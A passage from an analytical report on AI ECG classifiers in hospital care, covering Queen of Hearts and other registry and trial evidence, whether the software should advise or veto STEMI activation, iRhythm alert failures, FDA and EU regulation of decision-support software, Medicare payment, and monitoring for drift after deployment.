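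| Who may stand down | Interventional cardiologist, after speaking to the emergency physician | Doctor who has seen the trace and spoken to the patient | Ordering doctor |
| Record | All times, the decision and its reason, the angiogram result | Every call attempted, the patient's symptoms, the doctor's decision | Echocardiogram result, or the reason for not ordering one |

The screening column resembles the process in EAGLE, a primary care trial of a classifier for weak heart pumping. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that doctors got an email suggesting an echocardiogram for each positive result. They got further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining. Negative results went into the patient's record without an email, which kept the number of messages down.

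### What the US registry measured

The most-quoted evidence for using Queen of Hearts in the first column is a registry of 1,032 emergency activations at three US centres between January 2020 and May 2024. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* reports that researchers found the patients in activation logs and later ran the software on their first ECGs. They counted a STEMI as confirmed if an angiogram showed the blockage responsible and a blood test showed heart muscle damage. By this standard, 601 patients had a STEMI and 431 did not.

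| Measure | Software | Usual reading | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks detected on the first ECG | 92.0% (553) | 71.0% (427) | 601 patients with a confirmed STEMI |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 29.0% | Patients without a STEMI |
| False-positive activations | 7.9% | 41.8% | Stated as the 431 patients without a STEMI, but probably all 1,032 activations |

The last row is hard to interpret. The published counts are 34 of 431 (7.9%) for the software and 180 of 431 (41.8%) for usual care. But if the software's specificity was 81%, it wrongly flagged 19% of the 431 patients without a STEMI, or about 82. Those 82 are 7.9% of all 1,032 activations, and the 431 are 41.8%. The two rates therefore fit much better as shares of all activations, which would mean the software left about 82 false activations, not 34.

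Nobody acted on the software's results, so the fall from 41.8% to 7.9% is a calculation of what would have happened if hospitals had activated only when it flagged the ECG. Under that policy, hospitals would also not have activated for the 48 patients with a confirmed STEMI whom the software missed on the first ECG. *AI-Powered ECG Interpretation Found Better than Standard ECG in Acute MI* (Aggarwal, 2025) adds that Powerful Medical supported the registry and that the analysis did not cover deaths or the extent of heart damage.

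The registry can't show how many false alarms the software would raise in ordinary chest pain, because it includes only patients who had already alarmed a doctor or an ambulance crew. Most people with chest pain have an ECG that raises no concern, and the registry leaves them out. If a hospital applied the registry's 81% specificity to 10,000 chest-pain patients, of whom 1.9% have a blocked artery, it would expect about 1,860 false alarms. In the Swedish departments, where Lindow and colleagues included nearly everyone with chest pain, the software raised about 97 per 10,000.

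The same selection makes the doctors look worse than they are. The registry has no record of harmless ECGs that doctors correctly dismissed, because nobody activated the team, so the specificity of 29% describes only the cases that went wrong or nearly did. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports a test on 1,524 patients with heart-related symptoms at a Korean hospital, regardless of whether anyone had activated the team. Here, unlike in the registry, the software's specificity for STEMI was lower than the doctors' (75.9% against 84.5%), although it found more of the heart attacks (96.7% against 68.3%). The reference standard was an expert panel's judgement, so the rates are not directly comparable with the registry's.

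*Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* covers 2,523 activations from a second US registry, which has the same limitation. The software flagged 93.8% of the 2,076 patients whose heart attack had a visible culprit lesion in the arteries. It did not flag 79.7% of the patients who had no heart attack, but there were only 133 of them. The other 314 had a heart attack without a culprit lesion, and whether a flag in those patients is a false alarm depends on the definition.

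### Advice or veto

The Houston study shows what would happen if a hospital let the software cancel an activation. Cooper and colleagues took 454 consecutive activations from 2022 and 2023 and excluded 150, many because the ECG was missing. Powerful Medical ran Queen of Hearts on the other 304 without knowing the outcomes.

| Software's result | Blocked or nearly blocked artery | False activation | Total |
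|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 166 | 32 | 198 |
| Negative | 20 | 86 | 106 |
| Total | 186 | 118 | 304 |

Letting a negative result veto activation of the team would have prevented 86 false activations, but it would also have stopped 20 true ones and delayed those patients' treatment. These 20 patients were 19% of the 106 with a negative result. By the threshold formula, cancelling at a 19% risk makes sense only if a missed occlusion is less than 4.3 times as bad as a needless activation.

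A rough estimate suggests that the harm is much worse than that. In Dziewierz and colleagues' figures, patients treated at 150 minutes had 27 more deaths per 1,000 than those treated at 90. If a veto delayed the 20 patients by that hour, and delay caused the whole difference, the veto would cause about half a death over the two years, or one death for about every 160 false activations avoided. The real delay could be far longer than an hour. In the Swedish departments, patients with a blocked artery whom the software did not flag waited a median of 19 hours for an angiogram.

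False activations also do harm. They expose patients to an invasive procedure, wake tired staff and keep the team from treating anyone else. But Cooper and colleagues considered 20 of the 86 activations that the veto would have stopped to be appropriate given what doctors knew at the time, so 66 were avoidable waste.

If the same negative result were treated as advice, it would prompt a second look while the team is on its way. The emergency physician would call the interventional cardiologist, who would look at the ECG and ask about the patient's pain, blood pressure and earlier traces. In Houston this would have meant 106 calls in two years, or about one a week. Suppose the cardiologist correctly stood down 60 of the 86 false activations and wrongly stood down five of the 20 true ones. The hospital would avoid 12 false activations for each patient delayed, compared with about four under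 the veto. The arrangement is worth having only if cardiologists do better than the software alone. Nobody has measured how well they would do, and automation bias could pull their decisions towards the software's answer.

The advice deserves more weight in some patients than in others. Thickened heart muscle was the most common cause of false activations, and the software cleared 15 of the 17 patients who had it. It also cleared all seven false activations in patients with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that distorts the ST segment. It cleared only nine of 16 after a cardiac arrest, and only five of 14 when doctors never found an explanation for the ST changes. These counts cover only false activations, so they don't measure how often the software misses a real blockage in someone with thickened muscle.

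Acting on a positive result, by contrast, speeds up treatment. In Houston, 166 of 198 positive results were right, which would justify activating the team at once for patients like these. In ordinary chest pain, only about half were right, but the five Swedish departments would have had just 480 positive results in 20 months, or about one a week each. A doctor could review every one within minutes without much extra work. Under the protocol in the table, a positive result therefore summons the emergency physician, who decides whether to call the team, and the software cannot cancel a call. Cooper and colleagues similarly conclude that the software can help with decisions but "should not be used as a stand-alone test".

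### A negative first ECG

The case against a veto is strongest for patients without raised ST segments. Powerful Medical's *AI-Enhanced Electrocardiogram for Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (2026) summarises a March 2026 study of 224 such patients, all of whom went for an emergency angiogram. An investigational version of Queen of Hearts detected 75 of the 129 occlusions (58%) on the first ECG. Its negative predictive value was 57%, so roughly 43% of patients with a negative result had an occlusion.

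The summary also says that false positives fell from 42% to 22% with the software, but these percentages appear to have different denominators. The 95 patients without an occlusion are 42% of all 224 patients, while the software's 21 false positives are 22% of the 96 patients it flagged. Those 21 would be 9% of all 224 patients, but achieving that rate would mean delaying care for 54 patients with occlusions.

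Lowering the threshold still leaves many occlusions undetected. Lindow and colleagues evaluated the software at many cut-offs, and even at 0.05, a tenth of the default, it missed 167 of the 467 occlusions. Compared with the default, that setting found 57 more occlusions but raised 581 more false alarms, about ten for each extra diagnosis. Some ECGs had no sign that the network could recognise.

One reason an ECG can miss a blocked artery is that it records only about ten seconds. ST elevation may be absent early in a blockage, and an artery can open and close again by itself, so a later ECG may detect what the first one missed. In the March study, repeated ECGs cut the share of occlusions missed from 42% to 34%, finding about ten more of the 129.

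Results vary considerably between hospitals. In a prospective study in Bolzano, Italy, of 1,490 patients with suspected heart attacks but no ST elevation, an AI tool missed 27 of about 118 occlusions and raised only 17 false alarms (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model* (Alves, Viana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same software family found 58.9% of the occlusions among 812 Portuguese patients with heart attacks, while experienced cardiologists found 59.8% and had higher specificity.

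The Italian study's NPV of 98% is weak support for sending patients home after a negative result, because only 8% of its patients had an occlusion and a tool that flagged nobody would have had an NPV of 92%. A risk score that Al-Zaiti and colleagues developed from ambulance ECGs offers better support for an early rule-out. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, it ruled out occlusion with a sensitivity of 91% and an NPV of 99.3% in the data its developers used. It placed 69% of patients at other sites in its low-risk group. A score like that could help a crowded department decide whom to see first, though it would still miss about one occlusion in 11.

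A protocol should therefore set times for repeat ECGs after a negative first one. A reasonable rule is to repeat the ECG every 15 minutes for the first hour while the pain continues, and whenever the pain changes, and to call the cardiologist about pain that doesn't settle even if every ECG is negative. Repeating the ECG for everyone would produce more false alarms, which is a good reason to reserve repeats for people who still have symptoms or whose blood test results are rising. If the software wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients each time and the errors are independent, four ECGs would wrongly flag almost 4% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because one person's ECGs tend to look alike.

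### What the trials have tested

DIFOCCULT-3 is the largest trial of a response based on blocked arteries instead of raised ST segments. It enrolled 6,007 patients with suspected heart attacks at 18 centres in Turkey. The investigators assigned interventional cardiologists to one of two approaches, and each patient received the approach of the team on duty. Some teams followed the usual STEMI rules, while the others looked for an occlusion using clinical judgement, Queen of Hearts and a bedside echocardiogram.

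Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, report the latest results for the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. The usual guideline criteria for urgent treatment identified 98 of 1,287 patients with an occlusion (7.1%), while the new approach identified 811 of 1,274 (63.7%). The new approach lowered specificity from 96.4% to 79.9%, wrongly marking about 185 of 921 patients without an occlusion for emergency treatment.

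That is a large gain in detection, but the trial tested the whole approach, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the software rather than the echocardiogram or the doctors' orders to look harder. More than half of the patients in this analysis had an occlusion, compared with 8% in Bolzano, so a much larger share of alarms would be false among ordinary patients with chest pain.

The trial's primary outcome is death or rehospitalisation within a year, according to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*. A copy of the registry record on Syfrah lists a second primary outcome, the same events among patients who have an occlusion but no STEMI. Powerful Medical (2025) announced that secondary results showed reperfusion up to five hours faster and better short-term outcomes. The record put the end of follow-up in September 2026, and the investigators do not appear to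 have published the one-year result by early December. Until they do, the evidence that this approach saves lives rests on faster treatment, which is an imperfect guide to survival. Adjusted mortality barely changed when US hospitals cut door-to-balloon time by slightly more than ARISE did.

One earlier trial did report fewer deaths with an ECG alert, though the alert was not for heart attacks. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, involved 15,965 Taiwanese patients under the care of 39 physicians. The software used the ECG to estimate each patient's risk of dying and, when the risk was high, sent the responsible physician a report and a warning. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or seven fewer deaths per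 1,000 patients. The reduction was mostly among patients whose ECG the software had rated high risk. Among these patients, the death rate in the alert group was about two-thirds of that in the control group (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90).

The trial randomised individual patients, so one physician could have patients in both groups. Physicians who learned from the alerts might have checked their control patients more carefully too, which would make the measured benefit too small. The review of cardiovascular trials that also covers ARISE reports cardiac death rates among high-risk patients of 0.2% with alerts and 2.4% without. This result calls for caution because a warning message seems unlikely to produce a twelvefold difference, and because several of the investigators had financial interests in the system.

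Later work has not shown that alerts reliably change what doctors do. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a 2025 trial of a classifier for weak pumping among hospital inpatients. Doctors ordered an echocardiogram for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the control group, and 4.3% and 4.5% died, respectively. These secondary outcomes did not differ even among patients the software rated high risk. A warning about weak pumping points to an obvious next test, so it is hard to explain why a vaguer warning about death should have worked better. The named person, deadline and reminder in the screening column are meant to stop flags from being ignored, but the trials have not tested these measures separately.

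### When the alert never arrives

A protocol can also fail before anyone receives the alert. iRhythm, whose technicians read the AMALFI recordings, sells the Zio AT patch, which sends suspected arrhythmias to a monitoring centre while the patient is wearing it. In its *Warning Letter* (2023) to the company, the FDA said that it had cleared the device for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, but that iRhythm marketed it for high-risk patients and "near real-time monitoring".

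The patch could transmit only 100 patient-triggered events and 500 software-detected events, and neither the doctor's nor the patient's instructions included this limit. Patients with frequent arrhythmias, who most needed the alerts, reached it soonest. False detections would also have counted toward the limit, so a classifier with poor specificity could block its own later alerts.

After inspecting an iRhythm site, the FDA (2022) reported that the company had received 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that the limit kept from doctors while patients were wearing the patch. One patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, but the device did not report it until a week later. Another died after dangerous rhythms that the doctor had asked to hear about immediately, and iRhythm notified the doctor eight days afterwards. The warning letter mentions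 two deaths among the complaints. The complaints don't prove that an earlier call would have saved either patient.

iRhythm argued that the limit was a feature of the design and not a defect, and that it offered doctors a replacement patch when a patient was close to it. The FDA replied that doctors needed to know about the limit before their patients reached it. A hospital buying a monitor could ask the maker for every condition under which it stops sending data, then put each one in the protocol with a recipient and a deadline.

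Incomplete patient registration blocked other alerts, because the system collected the ECG but nobody could read it. iRhythm had known this since 2017. The inspectors found that the company had held back reports while it waited for billing or insurance information. A name, a phone number and the prescribing doctor are enough to act on a dangerous rhythm, so no other missing detail should delay an alert. In September 2022 the company began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete.

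The inspectors also found automatic tickets for home transmitters that had gone four or 24 hours without contacting iRhythm's servers, which the company had not treated as complaints. A doctor waiting for alerts cannot tell a lost connection from a normal heartbeat. The monitoring centre should therefore call the patient after a fixed period without data, such as four hours, and follow the same backup list as for a dangerous rhythm.

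## Getting the tool authorised as decision support

The FDA's complaint against iRhythm was partly about marketing, because US authorisation covers a stated use and a maker may not promote its product beyond that use. The stated use of nearly every ECG classifier in hospitals is decision support, a term that has a different meaning in US law than in a clinic.

### Two meanings of decision support

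An ECG classifier that only advises a cardiologist is decision support in the clinical sense, because the cardiologist decides, but it is still a medical device under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device, so companies can sell that software without the FDA's permission. The exemption does not cover ECG classifiers.

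The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The guidance does not bind companies, which can argue for a different reading of the Act, but it indicates which products the FDA intends to regulate. Software must meet all four of the Act's criteria to be exempt.

| Criterion | What exempt software does | How an ECG classifier compares |
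|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs it avoids | Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system | Fails, because it analyses the trace |
| 2. Inputs it uses | Displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Fails, because the FDA does not count the trace as medical information |
| 3. Recommendations | Supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis |
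| 4. Independent review | Lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on it | Fails if the decision is urgent, and probably if nobody can tell what the network detected |

### Why reading the trace makes software a device

The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, such as the ECG waveform or the QRS complex. Software that uses these patterns to detect heart rate, arrhythmias or structural abnormalities is therefore a device, even if its output is called a suggestion. In one FDA example, software examines five consecutive gaps between heartbeats, detects a possible irregularity and recommends a follow-up test. The FDA treats it as a device, just like the version that diagnoses atrial fibrillation (AF).

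The FDA counts an ECG report that a health professional has annotated with "signs of Atrial Fibrillation" as medical information. Software that uses the report and not the trace may therefore be exempt.

| Software in the FDA's examples | What it works from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detects AF | ECG waveform | Device |
| Suggests a follow-up test for a possible irregular rhythm | Five consecutive gaps between beats | Device |
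| Lists treatment options for AF in order of priority | AF diagnosis in the report of a long recording | Exempt if the doctor can also review the basis for the list |
| Identifies patients who may be having a heart attack | ST-segment changes in an ECG report, plus blood tests | Device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and the decision is urgent |

The distinction is reasonable, since a doctor with a textbook could do what this software does, which is match a diagnosis to a treatment guideline. But exempt software depends on the diagnosis being right. Given one of the uncorrected false AF labels in the 2004 study, it would have suggested anticoagulants the patient didn't need, and the FDA would never have reviewed it.

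The FDA also generally treats results from an authorised device as medical information if the device is used according to its label. An exempt program could therefore take a cleared classifier's result as its input. If the classifier's label requires a clinician to interpret the result first, a program that used the result without that interpretation would probably not meet this condition.

One product can contain both kinds of software. The FDA cleared the SafeBeat Rx App in February 2026. The app uses machine learning to make provisional measurements of ECG intervals, including the QT interval, which some rhythm drugs can lengthen dangerously. According to the submission text that Innolitics hosts, the app also has optional "non-device functions", such as suggesting doses of those drugs in line with the manufacturers' labels. The exemption covers only the dosing function. If it uses the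 app's own measurements, an error in measuring the QT interval could lead to a wrong dose, so the clinician's check of that measurement matters for both functions.

The exemption covers only software that makes recommendations to health professionals, not software that advises patients. The FDA reviewed Apple's smartwatch ECG app as a device in 2018, even though the regulation written for it, which Innolitics reproduces, describes such software as "not intended to provide a diagnosis".

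### Automation bias and urgency

The FDA recommends that, to meet the independent review criterion, a maker state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing or unexpected data. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor can't find out which variables influenced the recommendation. A neural network that reads ECGs already counts as a device because it analyses the trace, but it would have the same problem even if it were not a device.

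The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician has to act. It reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. It supports this with a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decision aids, so the evidence comes from outside medicine, though most emergency physicians would find the claim plausible. The FDA concludes that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent review criterion.

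Urgency can change the regulatory status of otherwise identical software. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The exemption therefore covers software that a clinician can check and has time to check. EchoNext fails the first condition, since even its project leader can't see what it detects, and Queen of Hearts fails the second. Both need FDA authorisation as devices, which gives patients some protection because the agency examines the software's accuracy. But the labels on such devices typically leave the decision to the clinician. The FDA refuses the exemption because a hurried clinician will rely too heavily on the software, and that is just as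 true after authorisation.

### Viz HCM and the notification regulation

Most makers get a moderate-risk device authorised through a 510(k) submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. When no such product exists, the maker can submit a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency writes a regulation for the new type of device, and later makers can submit a 510(k) comparing their products with the first one.

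Viz.ai made such a request in January 2023 for Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The FDA granted it that August and created 21 CFR 870.2380, a regulation for "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* defines this as software that suggests how likely a single condition is, as "the basis for further testing". The software is not meant to give diagnostic-quality output or to detect arrhythmias.

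The regulation puts these products in class II, the middle of three US risk classes, and adds special controls, which are requirements specific to this type of device. A maker has to:

- test the software on representative real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that did not supply training data
- report its accuracy for each site, relevant demographic group and type of ECG machine
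- justify its accuracy targets by the risks of the follow-up tests
- assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output
- warn users not to treat the absence of a flag as a reason to skip follow-up
- state that the output does not replace a full clinical evaluation and may not be sufficient as the sole basis for further testing.

The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the definition. When the tool flags a patient with no symptoms, the doctor may have no other reason to order a test, and the FDA considered finding HCM in such patients the main benefit.

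Viz.ai tested the software on 3,196 ECGs, 291 of them from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). Sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity was 99.1%. At a prevalence of 0.2%, 20 of every 10,000 patients would have HCM. The software would flag about 14 of them and miss about six. It would also flag about 86 people without HCM, giving a positive predictive value of 13.7%. The FDA accepted this performance because HCM is hard to diagnose and follow-up testing carries little risk.

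The evidence has weaknesses that matter to hospitals elsewhere. All three test hospitals were in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in Salem. Sensitivity was 57.5% in Salem and at least 70% at the other two. It was also lower in women (61.2%) than in men (75.0%). The reviewers counted some patients as healthy because their charts did not mention HCM, so a few of the apparent false positives may have been undiagnosed cases.

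The FDA identified missed disease as the main risk and wrote that the specificity was high enough to address it. This reasoning is hard to follow, because specificity measures false alarms. The software missed nearly a third of the patients with HCM, and they are protected instead by the instruction not to treat a negative result as ruling out the disease.

The FDA also listed over-reliance on the output as a risk, to be addressed through labelling and a usability test. Sixteen clinicians tried the software in two scenarios. All understood that they should not use it to make a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the flag. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a common misunderstanding. If 17% of users misunderstood the output, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of 16 testers would misunderstand it.

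The participants were also all cardiologists. The FDA thought this was probably adequate, because the software is meant to prompt referrals and other clinicians would be more inclined to refer a flagged patient. That may be true, but in the 2025 trial of a classifier for weak heart pumping, doctors who received the AI results ordered no more echocardiograms than those who did not.

### What followed Viz HCM

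In 2025 the FDA cleared detectors of weak heart pumping from Bunkerhill Health and Anumana under the Viz HCM regulation, according to *QYE*, a page in RegDataLab's database of device records. It cleared EchoNext under the same regulation in June 2026, according to RegDataLab's *QXO*. The regulation covers software that identifies a single condition. EchoNext looks for several, so the FDA presumably counts them together as one condition, structural heart disease.

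A De Novo request need not take much longer than a 510(k) submission. The FDA took 205 days to decide on the De Novo request for Viz HCM. It took 199 days to decide on Bunkerhill's 510(k), according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The same record shows that Bunkerhill had no authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for updating its software without a new submission.

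In September 2026 the FDA published in the Federal Register its formal order classifying the Viz HCM type of device. The FDA's device news page, *CDRH New* (2026), lists the order under 10 September. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, gives its number as 2026-18612 and its effective date as 11 September. The classification had applied since 3 August 2023, so the order changed little for makers, several of whom had already used the regulation.

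Software that detects arrhythmias falls under a different regulation, and much of it can cite a long line of older products. In October 2026 Monebo Technologies announced 510(k) clearance for a library of ECG analysis code that other companies can build into their devices. Hodson (2026) reports in *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library* that 51 later clearances trace back to Monebo's earlier libraries. A company that uses a cleared library starts with a tested component, but the library's clearance doesn't show that the finished product works with the company's own patients and electrodes.

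### Two labels for two kinds of urgency

The FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH in August 2026, with a label much like that of Viz HCM. Hodson reports that the tool looks for signs of raised pressure in the lung arteries (a mean above 20 mmHg) in people not already diagnosed with pulmonary hypertension. Tempus says doctors should not use it as a stand-alone diagnostic tool, to monitor patients over time or on paced rhythms. They should interpret the result together with the original ECG, the patient's symptoms and history, and other tests.

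Doctors can follow most of that advice. The patient's symptoms and history may well change how likely the disease is. The original ECG will help them notice a paced rhythm or a misplaced electrode, but it is a poor check on the finding itself.

The September 2026 authorisation of Queen of Hearts covers a more urgent decision. Yesil (2026) confirms in *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* that the authorisation was a De Novo, so the FDA treated the product as a new type of device. The Viz HCM regulation would have been a poor fit, probably because it covers software that prompts routine follow-up.

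| | Tempus ECG-PH | Queen of Hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 510(k), August 2026 | De Novo, September 2026 |
| Looks for | Signs of pulmonary hypertension | Heart attacks with raised ST segments, and equivalent patterns |
| Who acts on the result | A doctor, using it with the ECG, symptoms, history and other tests | A cardiologist, urgently |
| Cost of a slow response | Usually small | Lost heart muscle, or death |

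MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical’s AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026) describes the software as an aid to identifying heart attack risk quickly. Powerful Medical refers to urgent review by a cardiologist but does not specify what happens when a hospital has no cardiologist on duty, or whether an emergency physician may act on a flag before the review. A hospital should look for the answers in the FDA's decision summary and the instructions for use, since a press release has no legal force as a label.

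These announcements also use "approval" loosely. Strictly, the FDA approves the highest-risk devices after a fuller review, clears 510(k) devices and grants De Novo requests. Viz HCM's main clinical evidence was a test of its accuracy on previously recorded ECGs, but a hospital that reads "FDA-approved" might assume that the maker had to show in a trial that the device benefits patients.

### What a label can and cannot do

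A label limits what the maker can claim, and the FDA can enforce that limit, as it did with iRhythm. Before the FDA authorised Queen of Hearts, Powerful Medical marked the software as investigational in the US and "Not for clinical use". A label also gives hospitals a list of patients to exclude, such as those with pacemakers, and doctors grounds to ignore a result that makes no sense.

But the FDA regulates device makers and generally does not supervise how doctors practise medicine. Instructing clinicians on the label to interpret a result does not ensure that anyone opens it. With Viz HCM, a result could easily go unread because the mobile app lets users switch notifications off. A doctor who did so would not be breaking any rule in the label, and neither would one who ordered a scan for every flag without looking at the ECG.

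Yesil warns that emergency staff will ignore Queen of Hearts if it raises too many false alarms. Stricter wording would not prevent this, because the hospital's own protocol for handling flags determines whether review happens.

Supporters of these labels could reply that a regulator can't watch every emergency department, and that it's reasonable to expect professionals to follow instructions. That defence is fair for results a professional can evaluate, but weaker for hidden disease, where the label makes the doctor responsible for a judgement they can't make from the trace. The label also helps the maker, which can point out after a missed diagnosis that it told doctors not to rely on the software.

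A regulator could ask for more without supervising doctors by requiring usability tests with the clinicians who will receive the flags. These tests could include wrong results to see whether the clinicians notice them. The Viz HCM test measured whether users understood the label, but not whether they would catch a mistake.

### The rules in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. European law has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that a clinician can check. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in any of these classes needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices.

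Powerful Medical says that PMcardio, the platform that includes Queen of Hearts, is a class IIb device. A literal reading of the rule might suggest class III, because a missed heart attack can kill. The lower class is probably explained by EU guidance, which places software that guides a clinician's decision in a lower class than software that makes the diagnosis itself. The decision-support role can therefore reduce scrutiny in Europe, but does not remove it.

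According to an earlier notice from Powerful Medical, the company had certified PMcardio for sale in the EU and the UK but not yet in the US. So for a time, European doctors could use the platform with patients, while US doctors could use Queen of Hearts only in research.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

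This goes further than a US label, because some duties fall on the hospital. But a system can comply if a person is able to override it, even if nobody examines a particular result. Article 14 would not stop a doctor from accepting every flag. It is also hard to see how a maker could enable a cardiologist to interpret an EchoNext result, beyond explaining how often such results are right.

These duties do not yet apply to ECG classifiers. They were due to apply from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety certification, including medical devices, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028. High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027.

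The European Commission has also proposed, in a separate revision of the device rules, moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its duties would no longer apply to them directly. If that becomes law, the oversight requirements would have to come through device legislation. A maker planning a European launch should still design for Article 14, because notified bodies already expect makers to control the risk of users misreading the output.

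### What Medicare pays for

The American Medical Association, which maintains the US billing codes, puts AI services into three groups. Assistive software detects relevant data, but the doctor draws the conclusions. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data, but the doctor still interprets the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

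The payment codes for using AI to find signs of weak pumping and similar conditions in an ECG describe the service as assistive. One code covers an ECG taken at the same visit, and another covers an earlier recording. "Assistive" understates the software's role, since a flag for probable weak pumping is already a conclusion. By contrast, a separate code covers software that examines photographs of the retina and reports on its own. These payment categories don't determine whether the FDA regulates the software.

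HeartSciences says Medicare pays hospital outpatient departments about $136 for each assistive AI-ECG assessment in 2026 (Hodson, 2026, *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*). The company sells a platform for running such tools, so it has an interest in presenting the payment as dependable.

Medicare pays per assessment, so a hospital earns the same however likely the patient is to have the disease. If a hospital ran a tool with Viz HCM's accuracy on 10,000 patients at 0.2% prevalence, and Medicare paid for all of them, Medicare would spend $1.36 million to find about 14 patients with the disease, or nearly $100,000 each, before any scans. The hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity, used on the same number of patients at 2% prevalence, would find 180 at about $7,600 each.

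The payment rate rewards wide use, but the arithmetic favours testing patients who have symptoms or other risk factors, as the Tempus ECG-PH label requires. Medicare could reduce this mismatch by paying only for patients who fit the tool's label. It could also require a record that a clinician had reviewed the result, which would give hospitals a financial reason to carry out a review that the label can only recommend.

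## Monitoring the tool after deployment

Regulators mostly judge a classifier on how accurately it classified a fixed set of old recordings. A hospital may then use it for years, while its patients, its ECG machines and the software itself change. Such changes can alter the tool's performance, which is called drift. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that tests on past data give a baseline but are not designed to predict how software will behave in a changing clinic. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the tool's performance after deployment, although the errors that matter most are often the hardest to measure.

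### Start with a silent trial

In a silent trial, the software reads local ECGs but the treating doctors don't see its results. The hospital learns how many flags to expect, and whether the tool works with its equipment, before any patient's care depends on it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) recommends this kind of trial as part of a framework that no hospital has yet tested. For a detector of weak heart pumping, the framework also calls for estimating how many echocardiograms the tool will lead to per confirmed case.

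A hospital can't assume that anyone has tested its ECG classifier on patients like its own. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. That count covers every kind of AI medical device, and the search may have missed trials registered under a different name.

The quickest way to start is to run the software on last year's ECGs and compare its results with the diagnoses already in the records. This avoids the ethical problem of ignoring a live flag for a blocked artery for the sake of a trial. But most patients who have had an echocardiogram are people whose doctor already suspected heart disease, as in Otabor and colleagues' Boston study, so a PPV measured in them would be much too high for general use.

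Running the software for a few weeks without showing clinicians its results tests the live connection between the ECG machine, the hospital's record system and the software, which old recordings can't test. If the condition isn't urgent, the hospital can then offer a scan to a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients.

The hospital should keep the results as its baseline, along with the software version, threshold and ECG machine models in use. For the hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity at 2% prevalence, the baseline would include a flag rate of 11.6% and a PPV of 15.5%.

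### What the hospital can watch at once

Some measures are available the same day. Others have to wait until patients have had a test that settles the diagnosis.

| Measure | When available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Same day | More false alarms, different patients, or a fault in the signal |
| Distribution of scores | Same day | The same causes, often before the flag rate moves |
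| Inconclusive or error rate | Same day | Poor recordings or an incompatible machine |
| Override rate | Days | Worse flags, or reviewers who have stopped checking |
| Alert response time | Same day | Staffing problems, or doctors who no longer trust the alerts |
| PPV | Weeks | More false alarms, fewer true cases, or both |
| Calibration | Months | Different patients, or a different relationship between the ECG and the disease |
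| Sensitivity | Months, and only if someone tests unflagged patients | Missed disease |

The easiest check is to compare the number of recordings taken each day with the number of results returned. In the Philips case, where some heart-monitoring events went unreviewed for two years, comparing the number of events sent with the number received might have exposed the fault much earlier.

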